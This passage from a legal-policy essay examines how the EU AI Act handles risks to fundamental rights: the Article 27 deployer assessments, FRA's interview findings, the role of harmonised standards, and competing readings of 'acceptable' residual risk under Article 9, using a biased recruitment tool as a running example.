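These rules leave out many uses of high-risk AI. A private company that uses the biased recruitment tool does not normally have to carry out this assessment, though a city council would. Article 27 also doesn't cover the surgical robot, because it is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III.

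Where the article does apply, it addresses part of Mahler's objection. The deployer knows the context better than the provider does, and it must name the groups at risk and consider what people can do after being harmed. But the deployer still looks for "risks of harm" in the sense of Article 3(2), and the article includes no scale of severity and no limit above which the deployer must give up its plan. Nor does it expressly require the deployer to show that using the system is necessary and proportionate. EU data protection law does require this in its own impact assessment, which many of the same deployers must also carry out. Article 27 therefore uses the language of rights but omits the balancing that lawyers usually use to decide whether an interference is justified. Novelli and colleagues suggest that their proportionality test could provide it.

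### What companies and authorities do in practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and member states, studied how organisations handle these questions in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The report draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, with cases from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public, in focus groups and interviews.

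None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020, but other rights hardly came up. Nobody working on AI in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

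The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, although people may trust a system's output too much or be biased themselves. Some interviewees who described the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum applicant's speech to help establish their country of origin. The software may look like a preparatory aid, but if it makes a mistake and no official corrects it, the applicant may wrongly be denied protection.

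The interviews were too few to show how common these habits are across the EU. They also took place before the duties applied, when many organisations were still waiting for guidance, so they do not prove that risks to rights are impossible to assess. FRA thinks organisations can learn to assess them. It asks for guidance with practical examples for each field, and for public investment in studies and bias tests that would show which safeguards work.

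Still, the omission of whole rights matters for every method described here. A provider that never considers the right to work will not count its loss among the possible events, and using a severity scale or a formula will not correct that. An outsider may not notice the omission either. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, and deployers can carry out the Article 27 assessment themselves and, as FRA points out, need not publish the full results. A woman whom the recruitment tool ranked too low may therefore never learn whether its provider estimated her risk at 100 or 0.1 per cent.

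## Technical standards and the question of how much risk is acceptable

A provider that has estimated the risks of its recruitment tool still has to decide whether they are low enough for it to sell the tool. Article 9 requires residual risk to be "acceptable" but does not set a level. In EU product law, manufacturers usually look for such details in technical standards, and the AI Act uses the same model.

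### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write standards that supply the details. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal.

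From then on, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's request for the AI standards identifies those requirements as Articles 9 to 15, so the presumption can extend to risk management. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then make its own case that its system meets the requirements.

Standards also affect who checks that a system complies with the Act. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own systems, whether or not they apply standards. A provider of biometric systems may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt. Otherwise, an outside body must check the system. The European Union kept a similar condition for AI in regulated products when it rewrote Article 43 in 2026. An authority can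 still act against a system that follows every standard, but it would be arguing against a text that the Commission has approved.

### Standards for machines and standards for rights

Mahler's figure of more than a thousand standards for machinery shows how heavily product safety law relies on this arrangement. It works well for a question such as how far a guard should be from a blade, because engineers can measure the reach of an arm and nobody disputes that the machine should not injure the worker. But a standard on acceptable interference with privacy or equal treatment would require its drafters to decide how much of a right people should give up, and for what.

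In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or the political legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most people who write standards come from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. Civil society groups can take part, but the two scholars cite research by Christine Galvagna for the Ada Lovelace Institute that found these groups lack money, influence and sometimes the right to join.

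The process is also hard to follow from outside. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026. It also records that the complainant in her inquiry had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

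There is still a good case for standards on rights. None of the organisations that FRA interviewed assessed rights in a structured way, and a small company could use a standard to work out which rights to consider, whom to consult and what to record. Web accessibility provides a precedent. The European standard EN 301 549 translates disabled people's right to use public websites into requirements such as a minimum contrast between text and background. But legislators had already decided that disabled people must be able to use those sites, so the standard only had to specify how. Similarly, a standard for recruitment tools could specify how to compare the results for men and women and how many applicants a test needs, but statisticians have no special authority to decide how large a difference is tolerable.

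### "As far as possible"

Schuett reads Article 9 as a backup to the other six technical requirements. On this reading, the drafters assumed that some risks would remain even after a provider had met the requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and so on, and Article 9 obliges the provider to find those risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The provider has therefore done enough once the remaining risks are "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

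Fraser and Bello y Villarino examine that point in the proposal. They build on Mahler's argument that such a broad definition of AI made it hard to avoid disproportionate burdens, but note that he does not directly address the provision on residual risk (then Article 9(4), now 9(5)). Mahler had asked which systems should bear the heavy duties, and they go on to ask how much those duties require of a provider.

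The proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The Commission took this phrase from the EU's rules on medical devices but left out the accompanying definition. Under that definition, a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. ISO, the international standards organisation, gives the example of an electrosurgical unit in its guidance. Lowering the unit's power below the effective level would make it less dangerous but also useless, so the manufacturer need not lower it that far.

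The phrase had already caused trouble in medicine. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, treated it much like "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that lets a manufacturer consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop adding safeguards, since one more is nearly always possible. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" often means little more than current good practice in the industry.

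The two scholars expected the same evasions with AI and preferred Parliament's text of June 2023, which required that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", with help from experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. It also required providers to weigh measures against the system's potential benefits. To explain "reasonable", they turned to the law of negligence, where courts consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution costs and how much it reduces the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 km/h, for example, would save lives, but hardly anyone wants it.

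Giving cost and safety equal weight would favour companies, which have an interest in finding precautions too expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore suggest "as low as reasonably practicable" as a compromise. Under this test, English law generally lets a company omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The choice of test can change the result. Suppose the recruitment tool no longer deducts points from women, but ten women still lose interviews because it favours applicants without career breaks. One correction would restore nine of the interviews for €20,000, and a second would restore the tenth for €2 million. Neither would make the tool less useful.

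| Test | Where it comes from | Must the provider pay for the second correction? |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible, whatever the cost | The proposal, read strictly | Yes |
| As far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | Medical Devices Regulation | Yes, since the tool stays equally useful |
| As low as reasonably practicable | English safety law | No, if the cost is grossly disproportionate |
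| As far as technically feasible | Parliament's text and the final Act | Yes, unless other parts of Article 9 soften the test |

### The wording adopted and the cost-benefit reading

Schuett did not expect Article 9 to change much, because its requirements were vague and seemed uncontroversial. The negotiators kept its structure and the word "acceptable", but changed much of the text around that word. In Article 9(5) they adopted Parliament's "as far as technically feasible" and left out "reasonably judged". They dropped the instruction to weigh measures against benefits, and kept the involvement of experts and outside stakeholders only in Recital 65.

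Whether a provider may consider cost is debatable. Measures need only be "appropriate and targeted", and Article 9(4) mentions "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. Article 9(3) limits the provider's task to risks it can reasonably reduce. Gasiola and colleagues indirectly support considering cost, since they think the legislators weighed each rule's reduction in risk against its burden. But this does not necessarily mean that each provider may weigh that burden again.

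The drafting history, however, strengthens Ebers's doubt about whether a benefit can justify a risk under the Act, because Parliament proposed an express weighing of benefits and the final text does not contain it. Perhaps the most plausible reading is that cost can limit how much more a provider must do about minor risks, but can't excuse leaving a serious risk in place when the provider could remove it.

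Weighing benefits can also make the law stricter. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a provider may do everything feasible to reduce a risk, and the remaining risk may still outweigh the system's benefits. Article 9(5) separately requires that the remaining risk be "acceptable", so such a provider should not sell the system, even though a purely technical test would not rule out the sale.

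### The draft standard on AI risk management

The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must set criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, then judge their own system against them.

The two scholars had feared that the law would hand decisions about rights to standards bodies, but under this draft JTC 21 passes most of the decision on to the provider. Suppose the tool that favours unbroken careers selects 40 of 1,000 women and 60 of 1,000 equally qualified men for interview, so that a woman's chance is about 67 per cent of a man's. The tool would pass if the provider set the minimum for that ratio at 60 per cent, but fail if the provider set it at 90 per cent. Equality law might still forbid the result, but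 it would not set a percentage for the provider's risk file.

No single level of acceptable risk could suit both a surgical robot and a recruitment tool, and ISO 14971 also leaves the level to the manufacturer. But an outside body examines the manufacturer's choice for many medical devices, whereas most Annex III providers will examine their own. Under the draft, these providers are to take account of the state of the art, defined as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology. If the leading companies set loose criteria, those may become accepted as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention that Google, facing competition from OpenAI, announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted.

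The committee developed the draft from "product-safety-focused risk management" but applies that approach to health, safety and fundamental rights alike. The draft excludes risks to the organisation itself, such as a fine. A separate annex on rights covers differences in how the law protects them, and how to set criteria for acceptable interferences. The annex is "informative", so it offers guidance but adds no requirements. An informative annex is a reasonable way to start a discussion of rights among engineers, but a provider could follow the standard without following the annex.

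As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft. JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National bodies then consulted the public. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments from May to July, and the German consultation listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) ended on 11 November.

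Those comments may have little effect on the first edition. CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the national members approve a draft at the consultation stage, there is no final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. If prEN 18228 takes this route, the Commission could cite the text unchanged even if a civil rights group had made a valid objection to its treatment of discrimination.

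One AI Act standard, EN 18286, already has legal effect. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It concerns how a provider organises its work, so it does not fill the gap in Article 9.

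### What the 2026 amendment changed

Parliament and the Council gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and are now set for December 2027. The amendment does not change Article 9.

The delay also means that more systems may never have to pass the test. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a recruitment tool before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

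The amendment largely removes machinery, the field with the thousand standards, from the AI Act. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, it must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that providers can skip the overlapping duties, possibly including parts of Article 9. Legislators are thus returning some of the risks that engineers understand best to product law. Recruitment, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses have no comparable product law. For these uses, the general AI standards will have to deal mainly with risks to rights.

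The Commission could still give providers more help than the standard does. The Act requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. If these included worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable residual risk, they would partly meet Fraser and Bello y Villarino's request for a politically legitimate regulator to guide these judgements. Separate guidelines on high-risk classification were due in February 2026, and by mid-June the Commission had released a draft. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the draft as covering classification thresholds, the role of human oversight and interconnected systems. Those guidelines can help a provider decide whether its tool is high-risk, but not how many lost interviews are acceptable if it is.
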